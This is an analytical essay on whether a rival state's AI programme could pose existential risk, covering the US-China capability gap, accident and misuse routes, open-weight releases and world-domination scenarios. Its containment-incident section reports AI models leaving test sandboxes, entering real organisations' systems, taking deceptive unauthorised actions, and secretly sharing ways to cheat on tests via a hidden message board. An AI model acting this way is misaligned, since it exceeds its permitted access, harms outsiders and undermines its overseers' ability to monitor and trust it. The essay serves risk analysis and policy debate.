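# Whether a Rival State's AI Development Can Pose an Existential Risk

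## What the claim means and where the rivalry stands

Some people hold that the way one country builds advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity's future or permanently ruin it, and that other countries should therefore act on what happens in its laboratories. The claim is most often about China and made by American officials and AI executives. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States, so "rival" here can mean either country. The claim concerns the rival's development path, meaning what AI it builds, how fast, with what safeguards, under whose control, and how widely it releases the results.

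### Existential and global catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts a risk as existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or cause a drastic loss of its potential that could never be made good. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) similarly defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether it kills everyone or leaves survivors in a collapse or tyranny they can never escape. A global catastrophe, by contrast, is a worldwide disaster from which humanity could recover.

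A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be the worst event in recorded history. But if several billion survived, farming and government continued in parts of the world, and the survivors' descendants rebuilt after some generations, it would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one, because the long-term future would stay open. A government's takeover of the whole world would be an existential catastrophe, even if it killed no one, if surveillance was so complete that no later generation could remove the government and life under it fell far short of what people could otherwise have achieved.

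Both verdicts depend on assumptions. The war becomes existential if the survivors cannot rebuild, and the dictatorship is not existential if it falls after two hundred years. "Drastic loss" is also partly a value judgement. Officials in Washington and Beijing might each see a permanent world order run from the other capital as the ruin of humanity, but not one run from their own.

Much of the research on AI risk uses a lower threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if the event would kill at least 100 million people or cause comparable harm. Humanity could recover from some disasters that meet this threshold, so evidence of a catastrophic risk is not by itself evidence of an existential one.

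### The kinds of AI in question

Most versions of the claim concern AI more capable than anything now in public use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The expected date has since moved much closer, and a few researchers argue that AGI is already here.

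AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence through a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. In this loop, AI systems write code, design experiments and improve training methods for their successors, which then do the same work better. Each round may take less time than the one before. If that happens, a state that enters the loop a few months before its rival could be far ahead by the time the rival enters it. But as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production, which would slow their effect on the economy.

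Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Even careful developers can produce it, because they do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward behaviour that looks right, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. An unintended goal may become apparent only after release, in situations that training never covered. Such a system might do harm without being hostile, for example by using up resources that people need. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system.

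"Aligned" means only that a system acts as its developers or users intend, so an AI that served a dictator perfectly would be aligned.

### Four claims that often run together

Arguments about rivals tend to slide between four statements:

- A rival's path can pose an existential risk. Some mechanism leads from what that state does to extinction or permanent ruin.
- It probably does. The path the rival is actually on carries an appreciable chance of that outcome.
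- It poses more risk than one's own path.
- It justifies racing, that is, developing AI mainly with the aim of reaching AGI or superintelligence before others.

A rival state's AI development could pose an existential risk without posing one now, and it could pose one without being the greater danger. In an example with invented numbers, researchers in state A work out how a superintelligent system could escape its developers' control, but state B has no plans to build one. B's AI development could pose an existential risk but does not at present. B then starts a programme with a 2% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. B's programme now poses an existential risk, but A's is larger and further along and carries a 3% chance, so A is the more dangerous of the two.

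If A is instead careful, with a risk of only 1%, B's programme is the greater danger at 2%, but racing may still be a mistake. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one programme ends in catastrophe is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%. If a race leads both states to skip tests and this doubles both risks, the chance rises to 1 − (0.98 × 0.96), or about 5.9%. Racing would then have to remove about three percentage points of risk elsewhere just to break even, perhaps by stopping B from imposing permanent rule on the world.

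Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that authoritarian states could use superintelligence for world conquest, that China has a clear path to being competitive, and that every month of lead will matter. In the same passage, he writes that the risks are greatest when democracies and their competitors are locked in a tight race. He takes this as a reason to get well ahead, while critics of racing take it as a reason not to start.

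The argument that a dangerous rival justifies racing needs several further premises, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out. AGI must be feasible soon. Sole control of it must give a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other actor in the world. Who gets that advantage must matter a great deal to a nation's security, and the rival must already be racing or be likely to start. Even then, the argument shows only that racing serves the national interest. Showing that racing is right for humanity as a whole would also require showing that the world does much better if one's own side wins.

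### Where the harm could begin

The proposed ways a rival's AI could lead to disaster differ in where they start, which largely determines who can prevent them.

Harm may begin inside the rival's programme. Its developers could lose control of a misaligned system, or release a model that helps a small group of outsiders make a biological weapon. Nobody in the rival's government needs to intend either outcome, and the rival's own engineers and regulators are best placed to prevent both.

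The risk may instead come from an AI that works exactly as intended. The rival could use it to subdue everyone else and make its own rule practically impossible to change, a condition known as lock-in. Better alignment research offers no protection against this and could even help the rival, since a state trying to rule the world needs AI that obeys it.

Other states' reactions to a rival's AI development can also cause harm. A government afraid of falling behind might weaken its own testing and rules, leading to a fatal accident in its own country. The rival's development would contribute to that accident only through the frightened government's choices, and the government could make the same choices if the rival programme were imaginary.

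Finally, harm may come from conflict between states. One side might launch a preventive attack to stop the other from becoming stronger, or a crisis might escalate because both have handed military decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. Whether such a war would be an existential or a global catastrophe depends on the survivors, as in the case of the billion dead.

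Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of an AI race into being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control to AI. The first two correspond closely to a rival's use of success and to conflict between states. Loss of control, which they think could be far worse than the others, can begin in two of the places described above: the rival's laboratory, or the laboratory of a state hurrying to beat it. The remedies differ, because a government needs influence abroad to address the danger from a foreign laboratory but can address its own haste alone. Their division also covers only the effects of a race, whereas an accident or a reckless release could happen in a country that was not racing anyone.

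Some hypotheses are hard to sort by origin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list of catastrophic risks from AI includes two slow ones that no single state's programme would cause, though a rival's progress could speed up both. In one, successive AI-driven disruptions weaken one social system after another until they collapse together. In the other, competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, each of which behaves as intended, until society no longer responds to human control.

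### The United States and China in December 2026

The most capable public models are American. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose strongest public models are now Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a competitive model in June. The American frontier companies mostly keep their models' trained parameters, or weights, private, while China is a major source of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. "China's development path" is therefore shorthand for the habits of many companies, some of them probably much more careful than others.

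Estimates of the gap between the two countries depend on what one measures. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many standard tests into a single index. In its data, which run to the end of 2025, every frontier model since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in cyber abilities. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

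Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's front-end coding tests. A week after the release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government testers, found that its cyber abilities were better than those of GLM-5.2 but well below those of the leading American models, so the Axios headline was premature, at least for that skill.

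Percentages are harder still to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. These figures do not form one series. Combining Stanford's April figure with Bloomberg's June figure would suggest that the gap more than doubled, while Bloomberg's own figures show it shrinking. None of them measures how long it would take to catch up.

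The choice of test makes a large difference too. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found open-weight models from all countries four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Some developers tuning their models to questions they have already seen would produce that pattern. Judging by the 2026 evidence, the best Chinese models seem to be roughly four to eight months behind in general, but nearly level on some coding tasks. Developers in both countries have released newer models since these tests, and may have stronger ones that outsiders cannot compare.

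The American lead in chips is much larger. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories and supports export controls against them, argued in 2026 that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese models are "not far behind" in intelligence. According to The Decoder, an analysis that Anthropic cites puts the total computing capacity of chips from China's Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have made up part of the difference by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres and by distillation, which is training a model on a more capable model's answers.

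Both routes are narrowing. Since 19 November a US rule has required licences for large-scale Chinese access to advanced American chips abroad, and American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship. They also said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, and according to Gul, Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Tighter controls may therefore widen the gap in 2027 without ending Chinese competition.

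For China, the rival with stronger models and far more computing power is the United States. Any danger that depends on capability alone is likely to appear first in an American laboratory. China plays a larger part in a different problem, the release of open-weight models. These models are some months behind the most advanced ones, but no government can recall the weights once they are public.

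## Accidents and dangerous releases from a rival's AI programme

Publishing a model's weights is a deliberate act. A rival's laboratory could also endanger other countries by accident, if its developers lost control of a system they had built. The argument that such an accident could be an existential risk has four premises:

- The rival can build an AI system that is able to escape its developers' control.
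- The harm would cross borders.
- The rival is less careful than other states.
- Outsiders could not contain the harm in time.

The claim that a rival's programme *can* pose an existential risk needs only the other three premises, not the one about carelessness, because careful developers also make mistakes. Carelessness matters to the stronger claim that the rival poses more risk than one's own country does, but it does not settle the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state A has a 50% chance of building a system able to escape and, if it builds one, a 4% chance of losing control of it. For state B, both chances are 10%. B is much more careless than A, but its overall risk is 1%, compared with 2% for A.

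Harm from AI could cross borders easily. Unlike radiation, which thins out with distance, software can run on any suitable computer in the world. Rendall and colleagues add that AI systems able to copy themselves could come to outnumber people as well as surpass them. It is harder to show that the harm would be permanent. The world would recover if a runaway system shut down banks in forty countries for a month. To cause an existential catastrophe, an escaped system would have to survive every attempt to stop it, and then either kill nearly everyone or keep people from ever regaining control.

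Outsiders' ability to stop an escaped system depends partly on their own AI. If a Chinese system escaped today, defenders could use American systems that are several months more advanced to find and remove it. If the most advanced American system escaped, defenders would have no better system to use against it. By this reasoning, an accident in the leading state is harder to contain, so China has more to fear from American laboratories than the United States has from Chinese ones. The reasoning assumes that someone notices the escape, and it is weaker if attack is much easier than defence or if the escaped system improves itself faster than defenders can respond.

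### The case that China is the likelier source

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley compare China's AI sector with the Soviet nuclear industry. They point out that the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War happened at Chernobyl, an obscure Ukrainian power station, while the world was worrying about the arms race. A flawed reactor design and operator mistakes caused the 1986 accident, and the authorities' bungled response made it worse. Drexel and Kelley think that AI accidents could range from creating deadly new pathogens to hacking power grids, and that the danger is most severe in China.

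Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The report gives three reasons for what it calls the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China": the Communist Party is pushing to accelerate AI, it has a record of mismanaging crises, and it censors information about accidents. Rushing makes an accident more likely, and mishandling the response makes it deadlier. Censorship keeps engineers elsewhere from learning what went wrong, so the same failure can happen again.

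In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley also says that about four in five Chinese people are more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with about 35% of Americans. She is concerned about what she thinks causes this optimism, including a loose safety culture and a habit of making the public forget past disasters. She does not regard the optimism itself as dangerous.

Of the three reasons, censorship probably matters most for an existential accident. A government's skill in managing crises is of little use against a system that nobody can stop, and there would be no second chance. But smaller failures would probably come first, and a state that hid them would deprive everyone of the warning.

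Drexel and Withers, however, chose to study catastrophes rather than existential risks, because the AI capabilities needed to cause catastrophes were closer. They define a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and causes large-scale loss of life or economic vitality, and an existential event as one that overwhelms every state's ability to respond. Their examples of catastrophes include financial meltdowns and accidental exchanges of weapons. Someone who cites them to show that Chinese AI threatens humanity's survival still has to argue that the damage from an accident there would be permanent as well as large.

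### Chernobyl and other precedents

Chernobyl illustrates the effects of censorship. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown that exposed some of the design's weaknesses, but the Soviet authorities did not pass the lessons on to operators at other plants. They publicly acknowledged the 1986 Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Chinese officials similarly concealed the spread of SARS in its first months, and in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus.

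But other political systems have had terrible accidents too. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, came from a plant in democratic India whose majority owner was an American company. After the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, a commission of the Japanese parliament blamed collusion between the operator, the regulator and the government. China runs one of the world's largest fleets of nuclear reactors and has had no major reactor accident, which counts against an argument that starts from Chernobyl. A fair test would compare accident rates across many industries and countries instead of relying on a selection of famous disasters, though that is hard to do when one of the countries hides accidents.

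AI also differs from reactors in how much outsiders can inspect. Western engineers could not inspect a Soviet control room in 1985, but anyone can look for faults in a Chinese open-weight model, as the quick British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed. Chinese censors cannot hide defects in published weights, though they could hide an accident during training or one involving a model that a company uses only internally. For closed American models, outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

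Past accidents are evidence about how often organisations fail, but they do not show whether humanity could recover from a failure with AI. Chernobyl, for example, was a regional disaster. Drexel and Kelley report that estimates of premature deaths from its radiation range from hundreds to tens of thousands, and that the exclusion zone is twice the size of London.

### Safety practice in the two countries

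China's institutions have changed since Drexel and Withers wrote. In February 2025 prominent experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they describe as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) studies the association using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Some of the association's leading figures, who include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, appear to be genuinely worried about catastrophic risks.

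But the association mainly represents China abroad, and in mid-2025 it did no testing of its own. Several of its members did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests range from whether a model harms China's national image to whether it could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge. They also thought that the government's support came more from wanting a part in global discussions than from fear of AI, and that its immediate priority was economic growth.

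China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, lists loss of control as a risk and makes preventing it a guiding principle. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers loss of control as well as biological and cyber misuse. Both frameworks are voluntary. China's binding rules require firms to assess public chatbots and register them before launch, but those assessments focus on content, especially political content. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. This comes closer to regulating the accidents discussed here, but it still lets companies write most of their own standards.

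The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has independent experts grade AI companies on safety. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, as did the American companies xAI and Meta, and China's Alibaba received a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people. The graders rely heavily on published documents, so a company that does good safety work but publishes little would get a poor grade. Even so, the grades suggest that the main division is between three leading American developers and all the other companies, including other American ones.

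Leading American models also do better in direct tests. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) cites a CAISI evaluation from September 2025, in which agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as running programs or browsing the web.) That result concerns the safeguards in one company's older models. It is better evidence that a developer is careless about misuse than that it is likely to lose control of its models, since a model can refuse every criminal request and still be misaligned.

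This evidence moderately supports the premise that Chinese developers are less careful than the best American ones. It gives much less support to the premise that China is less careful than the United States as a whole, because that comparison also includes the least careful American laboratories.

### The 2026 containment incidents

The two laboratories with the highest grades also had the best-documented accidents of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Staff first treated the matter as a security problem but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, which makes this a small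 real-world example of misaligned AI.

The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's models set up a hidden message board in the spring and used it to exchange ways of cheating on cybersecurity tests. Nobody at the company found out for weeks.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm and suspended any cyber tests that might reach the public internet.

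The first search had missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In all four, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the real internet. "Escape" is therefore a strong word for these cases, since the models used a connection that people had left open. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, as is usual in such tests.

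The UK government's AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised and sometimes deceptive actions online during a safety evaluation (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

China's best-known case is less clear. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported in August that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government cyber-testing environment. Its source, the American company Frontier Security, took this as a sign of inadequate controls on the model. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reported that others blamed the configuration of the test environment. The same dispute could arise over Anthropic's incidents. A well-behaved model should stay within its limits even when the barriers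 are faulty, but a tester who leaves a gap in them has also made a mistake.

None of these incidents amounted to loss of control as defined earlier, because people could still investigate, suspend the tests and change the systems. But they make two of the premises more plausible. Capable models already act outside the limits their developers set, sometimes against outsiders who have not consented. Some developers and victims also took weeks or longer to notice, and a delay like that would make it harder to contain a more dangerous system in time.

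The incidents show that American laboratories have accidents too, and a Chinese official could use American companies' own publications to build most of the case that American AI endangers the world. They do not show that American laboratories are more accident-prone than Chinese ones, because Anthropic found its cases by searching an enormous archive and then published them. If a Chinese laboratory announced no such accidents, it might have had none, failed to look for them, or kept quiet, and outsiders could not tell which. This uncertainty is a point in favour of the CNAS argument about censorship.

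### The unilateralist's curse

When many independent groups can each take a risky step, the chance that someone takes it may be high even if every group is careful. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes this problem. Each group estimates for itself, with some error, whether the step is safe. The step goes ahead if even one group thinks it is safe, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the typical one.

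Suppose ten laboratories could each release or switch on the same kind of system, and that doing so would be disastrous. Each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the system is safe and going ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance of disaster rises from 10% with one laboratory to about 41% with five (1 − 0.9⁵) and about 65% with all ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

If one of the ten laboratories, in a rival state, has a 30% chance of error instead of 10%, the chance that at least one laboratory makes an error rises to about 73%. Closing that laboratory would reduce the chance to about 61%, because the other nine would remain. If all ten laboratories had a 5% chance of error, half the original rate, the total would be about 40%. With these numbers, a government that concentrated on the rival's laboratory would miss most of the risk.

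The example overstates the risk by treating laboratories' errors as independent, when laboratories read the same research and use similar tests. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of disaster would be 10%. The real chance is somewhere between that and the example's figure, and laboratories that shared more of their safety findings could catch some of one another's errors. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that a group give weight to the others' judgement before acting alone. That is easier for neighbouring laboratories than for rival states, which may suspect that a warning is a trick to slow them down.

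### How releases and copying spread capabilities

The curse applies especially to open-weight models, because one release makes a model permanently available to everyone. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer, repair a fault or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this with copies of published weights on other people's machines. Developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train the refusals out.

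Most Chinese laboratories publish their model weights, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Much of the motive for publishing weights is commercial, because a company with weaker models and fewer chips can win customers by giving away what its competitors sell.

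Closed models can leak as well, because distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such copying. A Chinese laboratory that copies an American model and publishes the result makes a restricted capability public within months, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Theft of the weights would be worse, since the thief would have the complete model at once. Better security at the laboratories that a rival copies would therefore reduce the danger from its releases without any agreement with Beijing.

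In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models. The joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party draws on classified briefings and on documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three American companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

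The chairs compare these models to equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. The chairs argue that AI models would be harder to remove because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

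Much of the report concerns commercial dependence and Chinese influence, which are serious matters for a government but far from existential risks. The first of its five groups of recommendations is to build an American alternative. American open-weight models might reduce dependence on China, but nobody could recall those either, so the danger of misuse is much the same whether a model is Chinese or American.

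### What evaluations say about misuse

The evidence of danger is strongest for cyberattacks. According to the chairs, an American frontier developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Z.ai's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The chairs add that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

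One paper concludes that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Its own example implies a gap of about five months, only slightly shorter than the usual estimate. More importantly, withholding a dangerous capability in April gave defenders about five months to prepare before something similar was free to download. That is useful for repairing software, but it is a short time to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations.

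The July assessment by UK AISI / CAISI was more reassuring. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The two findings are compatible because they concern different Chinese models, two months apart, and use different comparisons. The American developer compared Z.ai's model with an American model from the spring, while the government testers compared Kimi K3 with the leading models at the time. CNAS argues that such rankings are the wrong thing to watch, because a model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous whether or not a better one exists. This is surely right for misuse by criminals, since a stronger American model does not protect a bank with outdated software.

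Some of the misuse is already happening. The chairs describe a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China that runs on a DeepSeek model.

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed, and much of it concerns older American models. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. On the Virology Capabilities Test, published that spring, OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% of difficult laboratory questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. But answering questions is easier than working with living material. In mid-2025 the research group Active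 Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain.

AI has improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence about the models of December 2026, but it does show why a high score on a written test should not by itself count as proof that amateurs can make a weapon. CNAS was similarly cautious about biological weapons in *Red Lines* in June 2026. It judged that Chinese systems could "already contribute meaningfully" to offensive cyber operations, but said only that they "raise concerns" about biological weapons.

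### Whether misuse could be existential

Most of the harm that people could do with today's open-weight models would be catastrophic at worst. In a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts judged the likelihood and severity of 24 risks from AI between 2025 and 2030. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), they put the chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions at about one in five. That figure is alarming, but it includes cases where AI gains the capabilities and nobody is killed. An event that killed several million people would fall below the threshold of 100 million that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use for a catastrophe, and humanity would recover from it.

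Cyberattacks are especially unlikely to be existential by themselves. A long failure of electricity and payments across a continent could kill many people through cold, hunger and lack of medical care, but other regions would survive and could help to rebuild. The main exception is an attack that sets off a nuclear war.

A pandemic is the more plausible route to a permanent catastrophe, but it would have to reach almost everyone, including people on remote islands, or leave too few survivors to restore civilisation. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population within a few years, and European societies recovered. That recovery does not rule out extinction, because a designed pathogen might be far worse than any natural one, and an attacker could release several.

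Few groups would want this outcome, and those that have wanted it lacked the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and an apocalyptic creed. Its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. A freely available model that supplied the missing expertise would remove one of the main protections against such groups. It would not give them laboratories or materials, which governments can still control.

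Open-weight releases could pose an existential risk more directly if developers continued them as AI approached superintelligence. Once the leading laboratories had built systems able to escape control, similar systems would be on thousands of private computers within months. Outsiders would be unable to contain the harm from the day of release, because no one could switch off every copy and a single reckless user could run one without restraints. Chinese companies may stop open releases before then. Some of their newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to reports that the House chairs cite.

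## Whether a rival could gain permanent control of the world

Many of the Americans who want their country to reach superintelligence first fear the success of China's programme more than an accident or a reckless release. They worry that China's leaders will use obedient AI to rule everyone else permanently. Leopold Aschenbrenner sets out this fear in Situational Awareness, writing that those who have superintelligence will wield "complete dominance over those who don't". He argues that a dictator who had it could impose his will on other countries, end the risk of coups and revolts at home, and make his power permanent.

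The argument requires four claims to be true: a country that leads in AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage; China, if it led, would use that advantage to rule the world; its rule would last indefinitely; and permanent rule by China would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. If each claim had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. That figure would apply only if China took the lead, and it is currently several months behind.

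### From a lead in AI to world domination

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that would enable "complete world domination", which is much more than being the strongest country. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but during that time the Soviet Union took control of eastern Europe and built its own bomb.

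Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

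If progress were ten times as fast as normal, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. But a lead of four to eight months, roughly what American companies have now, would equal only three to seven years. For six months to equal 25 years, progress would have to be 50 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

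Winning the Gulf War was also much easier than taking over the world would be. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition did not try to govern it. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. When American forces overthrew him in 2003, they took Baghdad in three weeks and then spent years fighting insurgents. A state that wanted to rule the world would have to control several billion people after defeating their armies, though Aschenbrenner expects robots to do much of the policing.

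Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels, where a country with AI at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, reaching AGI first matters less than getting a long way ahead. People who expect a decisive advantage often seem to assume instead that AI at some particular level will dominate anything weaker, including AI just one level below.

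Whether anyone can get that far ahead depends on whether progress speeds up. Two countries might both reach level 15 in AI capability, one six months before the other. If every further level takes six months, the second country stays one level behind. But if the next level takes six months and each one after that takes 20% less time than the one before, the leader reaches level 30 about 29 months after reaching level 15, when the other country is at level 21. The second country is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has grown from one level to nine.

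The philosopher William MacAskill similarly predicts, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that an intelligence explosion would leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, because even a small lead could soon become decisive. In his summary of the paper, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that such an explosion will start within ten years.

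Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion would also make loss of control more likely, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. This is a good reason to be less afraid of Chinese domination, but not of the explosion itself, since loss of control could be just as permanent.

The leader would also have to stop others from catching up. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop the best-resourced state spies. A country that fell behind could therefore steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centres. This makes a close contest more likely, and lasting dominance by either the United States or China less likely. Aschenbrenner instead fears that China will steal an American system that automates AI research, run it with less caution and overtake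 the United States. But theft would also help the United States catch up if China were ahead, and American companies have far more chips on which to run whatever they obtain.

A rival would also have to turn its lead in AI into a lead in weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that AI advances would quickly produce military dominance. Armies need large numbers of drones, missiles and ships, which take time to manufacture however good the designs are. Aschenbrenner argues, however, that some attacks need little manufacturing. Superhuman hackers might shut down an enemy's forces, or a limited swarm of drones might threaten its leaders.

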